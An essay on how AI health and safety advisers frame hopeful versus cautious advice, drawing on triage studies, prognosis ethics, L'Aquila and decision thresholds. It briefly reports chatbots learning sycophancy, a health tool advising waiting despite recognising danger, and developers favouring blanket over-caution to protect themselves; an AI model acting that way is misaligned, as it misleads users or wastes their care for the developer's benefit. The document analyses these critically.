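# Hopeful or cautious: how AI systems should frame advice on life-and-safety decisions, and how designers can choose

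## What hopeful and cautious advice mean, and where a design sets them

People now ask AI systems for advice on decisions where a mistake can be fatal, such as whether to go to hospital, continue a relative's treatment, or leave home ahead of a fire. Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce answers word by word. Their designers set, on purpose or by default, how much an answer encourages the user and how much it warns them.

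*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of how chatbots answer people with symptoms, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which found that questions about personal symptoms rose in the evening and at night.

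Suppose a man of 58 wakes at one in the morning with a dull pressure in his chest. It isn't severe, and he ate a heavy dinner. He describes it to a chatbot and asks whether it can wait until his doctor's office opens. One chatbot might answer that chest discomfort often comes from a muscle or the stomach, that most people with his symptoms are not having a heart attack, and that he can rest and call his doctor in the morning. Another might answer that pressure in the chest can be an early sign of a heart attack, that people die because they wait, and that he should call an ambulance now. Most readers would call the first answer hopeful and the second cautious. But the answers differ in several ways at once, and a designer who wants to change either answer has to know which of its features to change.

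### Estimate, threshold and framing

The estimate is the system's judgement of how likely an outcome is, before anyone decides what to do about it: here, the chance that the man's heart is in trouble. The action threshold is the probability above which the system recommends acting, for example going to hospital. Framing is the choice of words, order and emphasis for presenting the same facts. Hopeful framing presents true information so that good outcomes and possible steps stand out, and sober framing presents true information so that bad outcomes and their likelihood stand out. (Telling the man flatly that his heart is fine would not be hopeful framing. It would be a claim that nobody can support.)

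For a caller with chest pain, 4% is a realistic estimate of the chance of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle that includes heart attacks. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, followed 280 people who contacted an out-of-hours medical service in the Dutch city of Alkmaar with chest pain. Thirteen of them, or 4.6%, had the syndrome. The rate among all callers is probably lower, because the researchers had full data for only 22% of eligible callers, who had more worrying symptoms than the rest. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, another paper on Dutch telephone triage, gives 1.5% to 3.6% for out-of-hours patients with chest pain.

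If the chance of a heart attack is 4%, it is true to say "this is probably not your heart", because 96 of every 100 people with that risk have something else. It can also be right to say "go to hospital now", because the other four have a condition that can kill within hours. That depends on where the threshold for sending someone to hospital should be, and therefore on how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to waste a night in an emergency department. The estimate stays at 4% in everything below.

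| Action threshold | Framing | Advice to the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Hopeful | This is probably not your heart, and if it is, doctors can do a lot for you early on. Go to hospital now. |
| 1% | Sober | This could be a heart attack, and heart attacks kill people who wait. Go to hospital now. |
| 10% | Hopeful | This is probably not your heart. Rest, and call your doctor in the morning. |
| 10% | Sober | There is a small chance of a heart attack, which can kill. Call your doctor in the morning, or an ambulance if the pain gets worse. |

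Tone is a poor guide to how careful a system is. The kindly worded advice to go now protects the man better than the grim advice to wait, as long as he goes.

A skewed estimate introduces an error before the threshold is applied. Suppose the system has an optimistic bias, meaning that its estimates are systematically better than what happens, and it puts the man's risk at 0.5%. Even with a threshold of 1%, the system would leave him at home, and a designer who checked only the threshold would find nothing wrong with it. With a pessimistic bias, the estimates are systematically worse than what happens.

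A good estimate doesn't settle the decision either. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, considered an AI that estimates a patient's chance of survival at below 5%. "That alone is not enough to tell us what we ought to do," she said in the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* She would view that 5% differently for someone who had been violently assaulted than for someone worn out by years of illness who does not want to go through it again.

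Deployed systems show the same gap between recognising a danger and acting on it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers. Three doctors set the correct urgency for 60 written cases, and the researchers ran each case under 16 sets of circumstances, some of which included a person playing down the symptoms. In one asthma case, the tool's explanation listed early warning signs of respiratory failure, but the tool advised waiting. More medical knowledge would probably not have helped in that case, because the tool had already identified the danger but did not reflect it in the recommendation.

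Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure this kind of gap. They asked models to rate a good outcome and its opposite, each from 0 to 100, and their score amounts to the sum of the two ratings minus 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 on probabilities, which they read as optimism, and −37.4 on how strongly it would recommend acting or not acting, which they read as caution. It scored +21.1 on the weight of opportunities and risks.

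This evidence is limited because the recommendation and emphasis scores come from a pilot that tested seven models on ten everyday scenarios, not emergencies. The score can also misjudge optimism. A model that gave success 90% and failure 10% would score zero even if 90% was far too high, while a model that gave both 55% would score +10 and appear optimistic. The results still support the narrower finding that a model's ratings can shift sharply with the question, so testing its probabilities can't replace testing its advice.

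### The errors, and how to count them

False reassurance means telling someone in danger that they are safe or can wait. A false alarm means telling someone who is safe that they are in danger or must act. In triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case requires, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care than it requires. Under-triage can delay needed treatment. Over-triage can also harm patients through needless ambulances, admissions and tests, as *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* points out for chest pain.

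A low threshold produces many false alarms. The telephone protocol in Alkmaar rated 231 of the 280 callers urgent, including all 13 with acute coronary syndrome. Of those 231 people, 35 had a major event within six weeks (a death, or an urgent condition behind the chest pain). The other 196 were false alarms judged by outcome, though many of those ratings may have been the right call given what anyone could know over the telephone. Manten and colleagues counted what later happened to people, whereas the ChatGPT Health researchers compared advice with doctors' opinions of written cases, so the two studies' over-triage rates can't be compared directly.

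Lowering the threshold for treating a case as an emergency reduces missed emergencies but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern across systems, in which the chatbots that under-rated fewer emergencies leaned further towards over-triage. A system can also do badly on both counts. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases fit for care at home, according to figures Hua and colleagues cite. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors. To do that, the system has to get better at telling the cases apart, or at acting consistently on the distinctions it can already make.

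A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance should occur. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell cases apart. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that a model can separate high-risk from low-risk patients perfectly while every probability it gives is too high or too low. Conversely, a system that gave each of the 280 Alkmaar callers a risk of 4.6% would be perfectly calibrated for that group but no help in deciding whom to send to hospital.

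### Why hope and caution are not opposites

In some cases, hope and caution are roughly opposite ends of a single scale. With chest pain at night, for example, a cautious system assumes the worst until a doctor has ruled it out.

Treating caution as assuming the worst fails when a family is deciding whether to stop life support for a patient in a coma, because assuming the worst then means declaring the case hopeless. If the family agrees to withdraw treatment, the patient dies and nobody can find out if the prognosis was wrong, a problem that *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* examines. A cautious system therefore avoids calling the case hopeless. European guidelines from 2025, which *The neurological phoenix* summarises, require similar restraint for patients after cardiac arrest. Doctors wait at least 72 hours and forecast a poor outcome only if at least two predictors agree.

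In both settings, caution means guarding against the error that nobody can undo. For the man with chest pain that error is false reassurance, and for the patient in a coma it is false despair. An instruction to "be cautious" therefore gives a model very little guidance until the designer names the error to avoid. Advice can also be hopeful and cautious at once. For example, "You have time to get out safely if you leave now" is hopeful about the outcome but strict about the action.

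Sometimes the system doesn't yet know enough for its advice to lean hopeful or cautious. Hua and colleagues sent ChatGPT-5.5 a message saying only that the user felt dizzy and wanted to know what to do. The reply first suggested sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of symptoms that would call for an ambulance, then covered common harmless causes, and only at the end asked the questions that could have separated these possibilities. Hua and colleagues judged that the user needed just a few safety precautions and those questions. One-sided weakness would have made it an emergency, while a skipped meal and a quick recovery might have called only for self-care. Combining reassurance with warnings doesn't make good advice, because the user still has to work out which applies.

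### Where a language model gets its manner

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Its developer then trains it further, a stage called post-training, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters prefer agreeable answers, this can teach the model sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, which describes how their models should behave, and train towards it. Finally, the company that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions, which users don't normally see. *SymptomAI* (2026), a paper on a conversational agent for assessing symptoms, prints several such instructions, including one to keep the discussion "conversational and empathetic". That wording affects how the model frames its advice but gives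 no guidance on how likely a heart attack is or when to send someone to hospital.

It is unclear how much each stage contributes. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training lowered their score in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family. Whatever exactly the score measures, developers' training methods evidently affect it, and in different directions. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, suggests that over-optimism begins before post-training. The base and post-trained versions of one Qwen model were about equally over-optimistic, each spotting only 19% of the weak proposals. With a harsher instruction, the base version spotted 98.7% of the weak proposals but recognised only 3.4% of the good ones. Neither study concerned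 emergencies. In the medical cases of *CARE-Bench*, a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved 10 of 11 models, but even then only about a third of answers stuck to asking for more information when that was the right step.

### Three positions on what a design should favour

Some people hold that an adviser should favour hope. People facing a grave illness or injury often underestimate how well they will adapt, and an answer that dwells on the worst can take away their reason to try. Brendel, speaking of decisions near the end of life, observes that some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it, and she says that the capacity for change and for hope "has to be taken into account". Applying this argument to the man with chest pain takes more care, because hope can encourage him to go to hospital or give him an excuse not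 to.

The case for caution is that a chatbot cannot examine the man, take his blood pressure or notice that his face has gone grey, and that a wasted trip would harm him far less than a missed heart attack. Mount Sinai reports that the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health advise people with worsening or concerning symptoms, including chest pain, to seek medical care directly and not to rely solely on a chatbot. But if a system sends nearly everyone to hospital, it adds to the crowding that delays care for the people who need it most, and its users may start ignoring its advice.

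Others would favour neither and aim for accuracy. They think the system should give the actual odds, admit what it doesn't know, and let the person weigh the outcome by their own values, because any deliberate lean steers people without telling them. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note from a research organisation, offers draft text for a behaviour specification along these lines. Under that draft, the adviser should be "honest, not sycophantic", leave the decision to the user, and question whether an important choice should be made quickly or alone. The worked examples involve executives and a legislative aide, not patients. Even if the system accurately tells the man awake at one in the morning that his risk is 4%, the designer must still choose the risk at which it tells him to go, and whether he reads the 4% or the 96%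 first.

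## What doctors and forecasters owe the people they advise

Doctors had to decide how much to tell frightened people long before AI designers did, and they reversed their answer in less than twenty years. *What to Tell Cancer Patients*, a 1961 survey by the psychiatrist Donald Oken, found that 90% of 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues reported that they had given the same questionnaire to the medical staff of a university hospital, and 97% of respondents preferred to tell. Only 264 of the 699 staff responded, but even if all the others preferred not to tell, more than a third of the staff would have favoured telling, compared with a tenth of Oken's doctors.

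In both surveys, doctors said they based their policy mainly on clinical experience. Cancer treatment had improved between the surveys, which may explain part of the change. Still, Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were relying on strong personal conviction rather than proper studies. A designer who asks experienced clinicians whether candour harms patients should therefore expect a confident answer that may be based on little evidence.

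Under the code of ethics of the American Medical Association (AMA), it is now unacceptable for doctors to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies when the patient can't make an informed decision. Patients may ask not to hear something, or ask the doctor to tell a relative instead. A doctor may also delay a disclosure that would clearly do harm now, but only with a definite plan to make it later. Doctors therefore have some freedom over when and how much to disclose, but the patient's wishes should guide both.

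Practice has changed less on prognosis, the forecast of how an illness will go, than on diagnosis. For *Attitude and Self Reported Practice Regarding Prognostication*, Christakis and Iwashyna (1998) surveyed 697 American internists, doctors who treat adults. About 60% found making predictions stressful, half feared that patients would lose confidence in them if a prediction was wrong, and 90% thought they should avoid being too specific. Christakis, a doctor and sociologist, later described the unwritten rules his colleagues followed. Ostfeld-Johns lists them in *Annotated Bibliography of References for Ethics of Prognosis Project*: doctors should avoid predicting, keep any prediction private unless the patient asks, avoid specific or extreme predictions, and be optimistic.

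Those habits have lasted. *A cross-sectional survey on health care professionals' approaches, challenges, and support needs* (2025) covered 104 nurses, doctors and psychologists who care for stem-cell transplant patients. Only 57% agreed that they would try to help a patient with an 80–90% risk of death prepare for the possibility of dying. One in ten said they avoided talking about death to keep from weakening the hope of a cure.

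### Hope as a duty, and its limits

The people who stay silent have a better argument than the old paternalism, which is that hope is good in itself and the doctor must look after it. Back, Arnold and Quill (2003), in *Hope for the Best, and Prepare for the Worst*, favour candour but agree that hope matters, since patients often name it as the most important part of how they cope. In rehabilitation, hope may also help patients recover. Amati, Grignoli and colleagues (2019), in *The role of hope for health professionals in rehabilitation*, interviewed eleven doctors and nurses at two Swiss clinics, who said that patients who see no chance of improvement often stop committing to the exercises that would help them improve.

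Fortunato, Scharf and colleagues (2026) go further in *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, an ethics paper on an incurable brain cancer, where they call fostering hopefulness a moral obligation. They cite research in which patients with advanced cancer who had more hope lived longer. That correlation supports the obligation only weakly, since people closer to death may have less hope because they feel worse.

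An older defence rests on the doctor's uncertainty. The Massachusetts Medical Society's *On Caring for the Patient with Cancer* calls it unforgivable to tell someone "I will give him a year to live", because the true figure might be three months or more than six years. It argues that this uncertainty leaves some room for hope, which a doctor can point to without promoting false optimism. The defence applies only when the doctor really is uncertain. It doesn't justify exaggerating the uncertainty, or avoiding the conversation when the doctor is nearly sure that a patient will die within weeks.

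The counterargument is that false hope undermines the patient's choices. A person who agrees to a treatment without knowing that it almost never works hasn't really consented to it. Back, Arnold and Quill report that patients who don't know how short their life expectancy is are more likely to choose measures such as resuscitation in cases where they rarely succeed. These patients may also miss the chance to make a will or settle a quarrel. Amati and colleagues heard much the same from people who value hope highly. One doctor described families who arrive believing that the clinic can make everyone walk and are then all the more disappointed.

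Fortunato and colleagues describe two studies suggesting that telling patients the truth doesn't destroy their hope. In one, 27 patients with advanced cancer scored the same on a scale of hopefulness before and after a talk about their prognosis. In the other, 672 patients scored higher three months after a discussion about the end of life. The rise doesn't show that the discussion caused it, because a great deal happens to a cancer patient in three months and the sickest may have been unable to answer by then. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the fear of destroying hope that keeps many oncologists quiet. Some patients with glioblastoma did report that a doctor had taken away their hope, but several of those doctors had used words like "there is no hope", a judgement on the patient's remaining life that goes well beyond the facts about a tumour.

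In *Information needs in terminal illness* (1999), Jean Kutner and colleagues report a small survey of terminally ill people in which 100% wanted their doctor to be honest and 91% also wanted the doctor to be optimistic. A doctor can do both by giving the real odds and then focusing on what the patient can still do, or on the pain the doctor can promise to control, but not by making the odds sound better than they are. Etkind, Weetman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 205 studies in *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* and found that patients usually want honesty with some hopefulness, but not false hope.

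Relatives mostly agree that doctors should discuss prognosis openly. Pallimed's *Families & Prognostic Disclosure & The Hammer* (2009) describes interviews with 179 people, most of them close family, who were making decisions for 142 patients on ventilators in a Californian intensive care unit. Of those interviewed, 93% thought it unacceptable for doctors to avoid discussing prognosis in order to maintain hope.

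However, Medical Xpress (2008) reports that 12% of family members of intensive care patients did not want doctors to discuss an uncertain prognosis. Douglas White, one of the researchers, took this as a reason not to use the same approach with everyone.

Malmström, Åkesson and colleagues (2020), in *Do I want to know it all?*, show that people who all say they want the truth can want very different things. They interviewed 25 Swedish patients with newly diagnosed gliomas, a group of brain tumours that shorten life. Most wanted complete information. A 26-year-old woman said that if she had ten years left, she didn't want to plan for twenty. Others wanted only the general direction. A few wanted "the good truth", meaning only the favourable part, and a 45-year-old woman feared that hearing a poor prognosis might make her die faster. The researchers could not link these preferences to age, sex,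 education or type of tumour.

The AMA's position allows a doctor to follow the wishes of the woman of 45 because she has stated them, but not to guess that she would rather not know. Such guesses are often wrong. Etkind and colleagues found a few studies in which older, more anxious or less educated patients were less likely to want a prognosis, but they also found that doctors and relatives misjudge individual patients' preferences, and they warn against stereotyping.

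### Errors that suit the adviser

The best-known test of doctors' forecasts is a study by Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont, published in 2000. They asked doctors who were referring patients to hospices in Chicago how long each patient would live, then compared the predictions with how long the patients actually lived. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports that, across 468 estimates, the doctors predicted a median of 77 days and the patients lived a median of 24. Only 20% of the predictions were right, even with a margin of a third either way, according to *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network*. Another 63% were too long, and 17% were too short.

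A forecast of 77 days is a serious error for someone with 24 left, because a daughter who relies on it could book her flight for next month and arrive too late. Most other research also finds that doctors overestimate survival. Of the results that the systematic review reports in days, thirteen showed overestimates and five showed underestimates.

Doctors add some of the optimism after they have formed their own estimate. Ostfeld-Johns summarises a later analysis by Alexander and Christakis (2008), in which doctors gave first a range for the patient's survival, then a single figure, then the figure they would tell the patient. Their answers became more optimistic at each step. Fortunato and colleagues cite another study in which doctors said they would give a frank estimate only 37% of the time, even to patients who asked for one.

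A forecaster who regrets one kind of error more than the other will tend to shade her forecasts in this way, and the effect can be calculated. If a doctor regrets each day of underestimating a patient's survival three times as much as each day of overestimating it, she minimises her expected regret by predicting the 75th percentile of the survival times she thinks possible. Three out of four such patients won't live that long. The patient assumes the figure is typical, so he expects to live longer than he probably will. In general, if she regrets each day of underestimation by *a* and each day of overestimation by *b*, the forecast that minimises her expected regret is the point below which a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the outcomes fall. With equal regrets, that is the median.

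A doctor can avoid this by saying which figure she is giving. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists to estimate, for each of their patients, how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. They followed 102 people with incurable cancer for a median of nearly three years, and the estimates were well calibrated. For instance, 10% of the patients died before the time that 90% were expected to reach. These patients were at an earlier stage than the people entering hospices in Chicago, so we can't attribute the better result to the question alone. But it shows that doctors can estimate survival without being over-optimistic.

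After severe brain injury, doctors seem instead to be too pessimistic about their patients. *Burying our mistakes*, a paper on uncertain prognoses, cites research that found this, and notes that a doctor's expectation of severe disability is among the strongest predictors that treatment will stop. One study it describes found that the share of patients taken off life support within three days varied from about 30% to over 90%. Differences that large are hard to explain by the injuries alone, and the paper attributes much of the variation to doctors' beliefs about what makes a life worth living.

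A doctor "hangs crepe" when he doesn't know whether a critically ill patient will live but gives the family the bleakest forecast anyway, supposedly to spare them a worse shock later. Mark Siegler, a doctor who helped found clinical ethics, described this policy of pessimism in his 1975 paper *Pascal's Wager and the Hanging of Crepe*. The phrase comes from the black crepe fabric that families hung over the door of a house in mourning. The title also refers to Pascal's argument that believing in God is prudent, because the believer wins everything if God exists and loses little if he doesn't. Joseph Friedman, a neurologist quoted by Business Insider, calls hanging crepe a "no-fail ploy". If the patient dies, the doctor was right, and if the patient lives, the family thanks him for a rescue.

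The motive dates back to at least the fifth century BC. Relias Media's *Hippocrates in the ICU* reprints a passage from that time saying that a physician who announces beforehand which patients will die will not be blamed.

Siegler rejected the strategy. He thought it could harm the patient, the family and the doctor, and he wanted doctors to let a family's understanding develop as the facts came in. The strategy protects the doctor's reputation whatever happens, but it ignores the risk to the patient if the family believe the forecast and act on it. J. Randall Curtis, an intensive care specialist, told American Medical News (2010) that families who are more pessimistic than the doctor may forgo treatment that could have helped.

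In *Prognostication and Bioethics* (1999), Christakis treats forecasting as a moral act for a similar reason. Many doctors believe that a prediction can bring about what it predicts, and he wants them to take responsibility for that effect. The belief is plainly correct when a family is deciding about life support, as with the coma patient earlier, though it sounds superstitious when applied to a tumour.

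Families may also stop believing doctors who are habitually bleak. In the study behind the American Medical News report, families of intensive care patients put the chance of survival, on average, more than twice as high as the doctors did. The gap was wider among families who trusted the doctor less. The report doesn't establish whether the distrust or the gap came first, but families who suspect that doctors are always too pessimistic have a reason to adjust every forecast upward, including the accurate ones.

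Advisers can also use true statements about death for their own ends. Fortunato and colleagues quote a study of filmed cancer consultations, which found that doctors most often brought up a poor prognosis while recommending treatment. When a patient resisted, the doctor would raise the possibility of death to win the argument. What these doctors said may have been true, but they said it when it would sway the patient and might not have said it otherwise. The same objection can fairly be made to sober framing that a designer uses purely to get compliance.

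### Reassurance and alarm in public warnings

Forecasters who address a whole town face the same temptations. By the end of March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a local man was alarming people with predictions of a large one. The government's commission on major risks met there on 31 March. Around that time, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed. On 6 April an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

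It was probably true that a large earthquake was unlikely that week, since most swarms of small tremors end without one. But the claim about energy was wrong, because small tremors release too little to make a large earthquake less likely. The reassurance also affected what people did. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Vincenzo Vittorini, a local surgeon, told journalists that on the evening of 5 April he and his wife talked about leaving but decided to stay inside, partly because of what the officials had said. She and their daughter died when the building collapsed.

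In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had carelessly reassured residents, some of whom changed their behaviour as a result, though newspapers around the world reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the other six and reduced the sentence of De Bernardinis, who had told people not to worry, to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld this in 2015. An adviser who thinks a risk is low may say so, but telling people to drop a precaution that means one cold night is a separate act, and needs a much better justification than "a large earthquake is unlikely".

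Weather forecasters have leaned the other way, for commercial reasons. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Forecasters call this a wet bias. Viewers resent rain they weren't told to expect, but hardly notice when predicted rain doesn't come. Local television in Kansas City was worse, with no rain on about a third of the days when its forecasters called rain certain. The National Weather Service, a government agency with no audience ratings to defend, was well calibrated.

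The wet bias is harmless for most viewers, but it puts caution into the estimate when it belongs in the advice about what to do. Suppose a builder pours concrete unless the chance of rain is above 15%. On a day when the true chance is 5%, she ought to work, but the forecaster reports 20%, so she sends her crew home. Had the forecaster reported 5% and added that people who hate getting wet should take an umbrella, both the builder and a nervous picnicker could have decided well. The forecaster has instead used a pessimistic estimate as a substitute for a low action threshold, and people with a different threshold can't correct the estimate unless they know the size of the bias.

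Official guidance for emergencies warns mainly against the error made at L'Aquila. *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tells officials not to over-reassure people. They should say what they don't yet know, show that they understand people's fear, and give people something useful to do. It also says the public forgives officials more easily for lowering an estimate of harm than for raising one.

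That last observation is true enough about the public, but an official who used it to justify inflating the first estimate would be hanging crepe. He would look good whatever happened, while the people who had left their homes or closed their businesses because of his estimate would suffer for it. A wide range that narrows as evidence arrives is true from the first day and protects the agency's credibility nearly as well.

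### What carries over to an AI adviser

The rules against deception carry over easily to AI systems because they don't depend on the adviser being human or licensed. If a model's best estimate is 4%, it must not give the man with chest pain a figure of 0.5% to calm him or 20% to get him to go to hospital. A designer who wants more caution can instead lower the threshold for recommending action.

Duties of timing and tact are harder to transfer, because most assume the adviser stays in the room. Back, Arnold and Quill tell doctors who mix hope with preparation for the worst to keep checking the patient's emotional state, and admit the approach may not suit everyone. In their sample dialogue, the patient says he doesn't want to think about dying, the doctor asks what makes it hard, and after a pause the patient says he is worried about his wife. A chatbot can ask the same question, but if the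 man closes the app, the chatbot cannot detect whether he got annoyed, fell asleep or collapsed.

Amati and colleagues describe an even slower method. One Swiss doctor said that when patients announce they will go home and cook for the family, he takes them to the clinic's kitchen, where they find that making coffee takes them twenty minutes. They lower their own expectations, among people who will see them again the next morning. This depends on knowing the patient over time, so an adviser that meets him once, in text, can't reproduce it with a well-chosen sentence.

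Several of the patients whom Malmström and colleagues interviewed learned by accident that they had a malignant tumour, some of them by opening their electronic health record. One woman of 36 had only wanted to check her medications. The patients described fear and a feeling of abandonment, and a man of 70 said that he felt deserted with the information. Unlike a health record, a chatbot can ask first whether the person wants the odds, and it can answer follow-up questions at once. So the Swedish cases are evidence against volunteering a prognosis to someone who came to ask about a prescription, but much weaker evidence against giving one to a person who has asked for it.

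Follow-up matters most where professional rules allow delayed disclosure. Fortunato and colleagues recommend that a specialist tell a glioblastoma patient at the first visit that the disease is incurable and will probably affect his thinking, but leave life expectancy to a later visit. Waiting makes sense because patients forget 40–80% of what clinicians tell them, many are in shock, the genetic results that sharpen the forecast may take another month, and people take hard news better from a doctor they trust. But this approach depends on a second appointment, and the AMA likewise permits postponement only with a plan to disclose. A system that may never hear from the user again can't make such a plan, so it may never get the chance to share what it withheld. Unless the product follows up, it should at least tell the user that there is more to know and who can explain it.

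The same gap matters when the advice is to wait. A doctor who tells the man with chest pain to rest until morning can call him at eight to check on him, but a chatbot that gives him the same advice won't follow up if he gets worse and doesn't write again.

Some people will tell a chatbot that they want only good news. Professional ethics supports respecting that wish for a prognosis, but not for a recommendation. The woman of 45 who wanted only the good truth was asking not to hear about an outcome she thought nobody could change. The man with chest pain may also prefer good news, but his outcome can still change. He can decline to hear the 4% figure, but he still needs to be told to go to hospital.

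A chatbot's way of framing risk can affect far more people than a doctor's. One doctor's habit of reassurance reaches only her own patients, and a colleague may have the opposite habit. If 100,000 people with the man's 4% risk describe their pain to one chatbot, about 4,000 of them have acute coronary syndrome, and a phrase that makes waiting sound sensible may reach all 4,000. Asking the same chatbot again is also a poor substitute for a second opinion. L'Aquila is a better comparison than the clinic, because one televised remark reached a whole city and everyone it misled was misled in the same direction.

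But uniformity has advantages. A developer can find and correct a bias in a single model, while retraining all the doctors in Christakis and Lamont's study, each with private habits of prediction, would have been nearly impossible. A chatbot can also ask every user what they want to know, which doctors often fail to do. White's objection to a single approach applies to a system that gives everyone the same amount of detail, but much less to one that asks people what they want and follows their answer. The exception is an emergency, when there may be no time to ask.

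Clinicians who expect to work with forecasting software disagree about how it will affect patients' hope. In British Columbia, researchers interviewed ten doctors and five nurse practitioners about algorithms that predict when a patient will die. One worried that certainty leaves less room for hope than ignorance does, and that a more accurate forecast might not make a patient feel any better. Others thought a forecast could change what people hope for, and one recalled a young patient whose poor prognosis had helped her decide how to spend her remaining time. Several wanted to keep giving ranges instead of exact figures. One worried that a health service would stop offering treatment to patients predicted to die within three months. These are the expectations of fifteen clinicians, not patients, and most had not used such tools. The worry about treatment is still the most useful to a designer,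 because it describes Siegler's wager with an institution in the doctor's place. If the service withholds treatment and the patient dies when predicted, the algorithm's accuracy record improves.

Developers also have a stake in how cautious their chatbots are. A chatbot that answers every question about a symptom by sending the user to an emergency department is unlikely to embarrass its developer. If the user was ill, the advice was right, and if he wasn't, he lost a night and is unlikely to sue. For the man with chest pain, that advice may well be correct, even if the developer's motive is selfish. Designers can check whether a warning serves the user or only protects the company by asking whether they would keep it if nobody could blame the company for leaving it out. To answer, they have to count the user's losses, including the wasted nights, as well as the company's.

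## Comparing the cost of false reassurance with the cost of false alarm

To count a user's losses fairly, a designer needs a way to weigh one kind of loss against another. For example, a man with chest pain might consult a symptom-advice chatbot that tells users either to go to hospital or to wait. If the chatbot puts his risk at 4%, its designer has to decide whether that is high enough to send him to hospital.

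The designer should begin by naming the decision to be made. Nobody can confirm or rule out a heart attack from a chat window, but the user still has to decide whether the man should go to hospital tonight or rest and call his doctor at eight. The details of waiting matter as much as the choice to go, since waiting alone until eight is more dangerous than waiting an hour with someone who can drive.

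If a man has acute coronary syndrome and false reassurance keeps him at home, he may die or lose heart muscle that doctors could have saved. If he is well and a false alarm sends him to hospital, he loses a night's sleep, may pay for an ambulance, and may have tests he didn't need. The harm from each error is the difference between his outcome with the error and his outcome without it. Missing a condition that nobody can treat therefore does much less harm, however deadly the condition is.

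The designer then asks which error people can undo and who is harmed by each. A false alarm wastes one night, but a miss can kill heart muscle, which doesn't grow back. The man and his family bear nearly all of the harm from a miss. He also bears most of the harm from a false alarm, though other patients bear some of it if they wait longer because of him. The designer can use these answers to set the threshold.

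### The threshold formula

Call the chance that the man is in danger *p*. If the service sends him in, the only error it can make is a false alarm, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. If it tells him to wait, the only error it can make is a miss, which has a probability of *p*. Sending him in has the lower expected cost when

*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm)

where C stands for the cost of each error. Gathering the terms in *p* gives the action threshold:

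*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The designer can set the threshold for advising a visit without putting a price on a life, because it depends only on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose the designer judges a missed emergency to be 50 times as bad as a needless visit. The service should then advise a visit when the chance of an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%, so it should send in a man whose chance is 4%.

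The answer is the same for a group of 100 users with his risk. Sending them all causes 96 needless visits, at a cost of 96, while keeping them all at home causes four misses, at a cost of 200. The service is right to send all 100, even though 96 are well and may later feel that it overreacted.

Often there is a third option, to find out more before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can withhold treatment, test first, or treat at once. Below the lower threshold the disease is too unlikely to justify the test, and above the upper one it is likely enough to treat without testing. For the man with chest pain, going to hospital is mostly a test, because the staff will examine his heart before they treat it. This is one reason such a low threshold makes sense for the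 visit but would be reckless for heart surgery. Asking him another question is also a test, and it has almost no downside as long as the answer could change the advice and the delay is short.

### Where safety favours hope

For the patient in a coma, *p* is the chance of recovery, and the irreversible error is stopping life support too early. Continuing in vain also has drawbacks, including weeks of intensive care, possible suffering, and the use of a bed that another patient may need. If wrongly stopping counts as 100 times worse than continuing in vain, the formula gives a threshold of 1/101, so doctors should stop only when the chance of recovery is below about 1%. At 2%, the patient will almost certainly not recover, but doctors should still continue treatment.

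Meeting a threshold of 1% takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a patient's chance of recovery is below 1%, researchers need to have seen about 300 patients with the same findings, none of whom recovered. (Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* cases without an exception, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*.) A doctor who has seen twenty such patients, all of whom died, can only rule out chances above about 14%.

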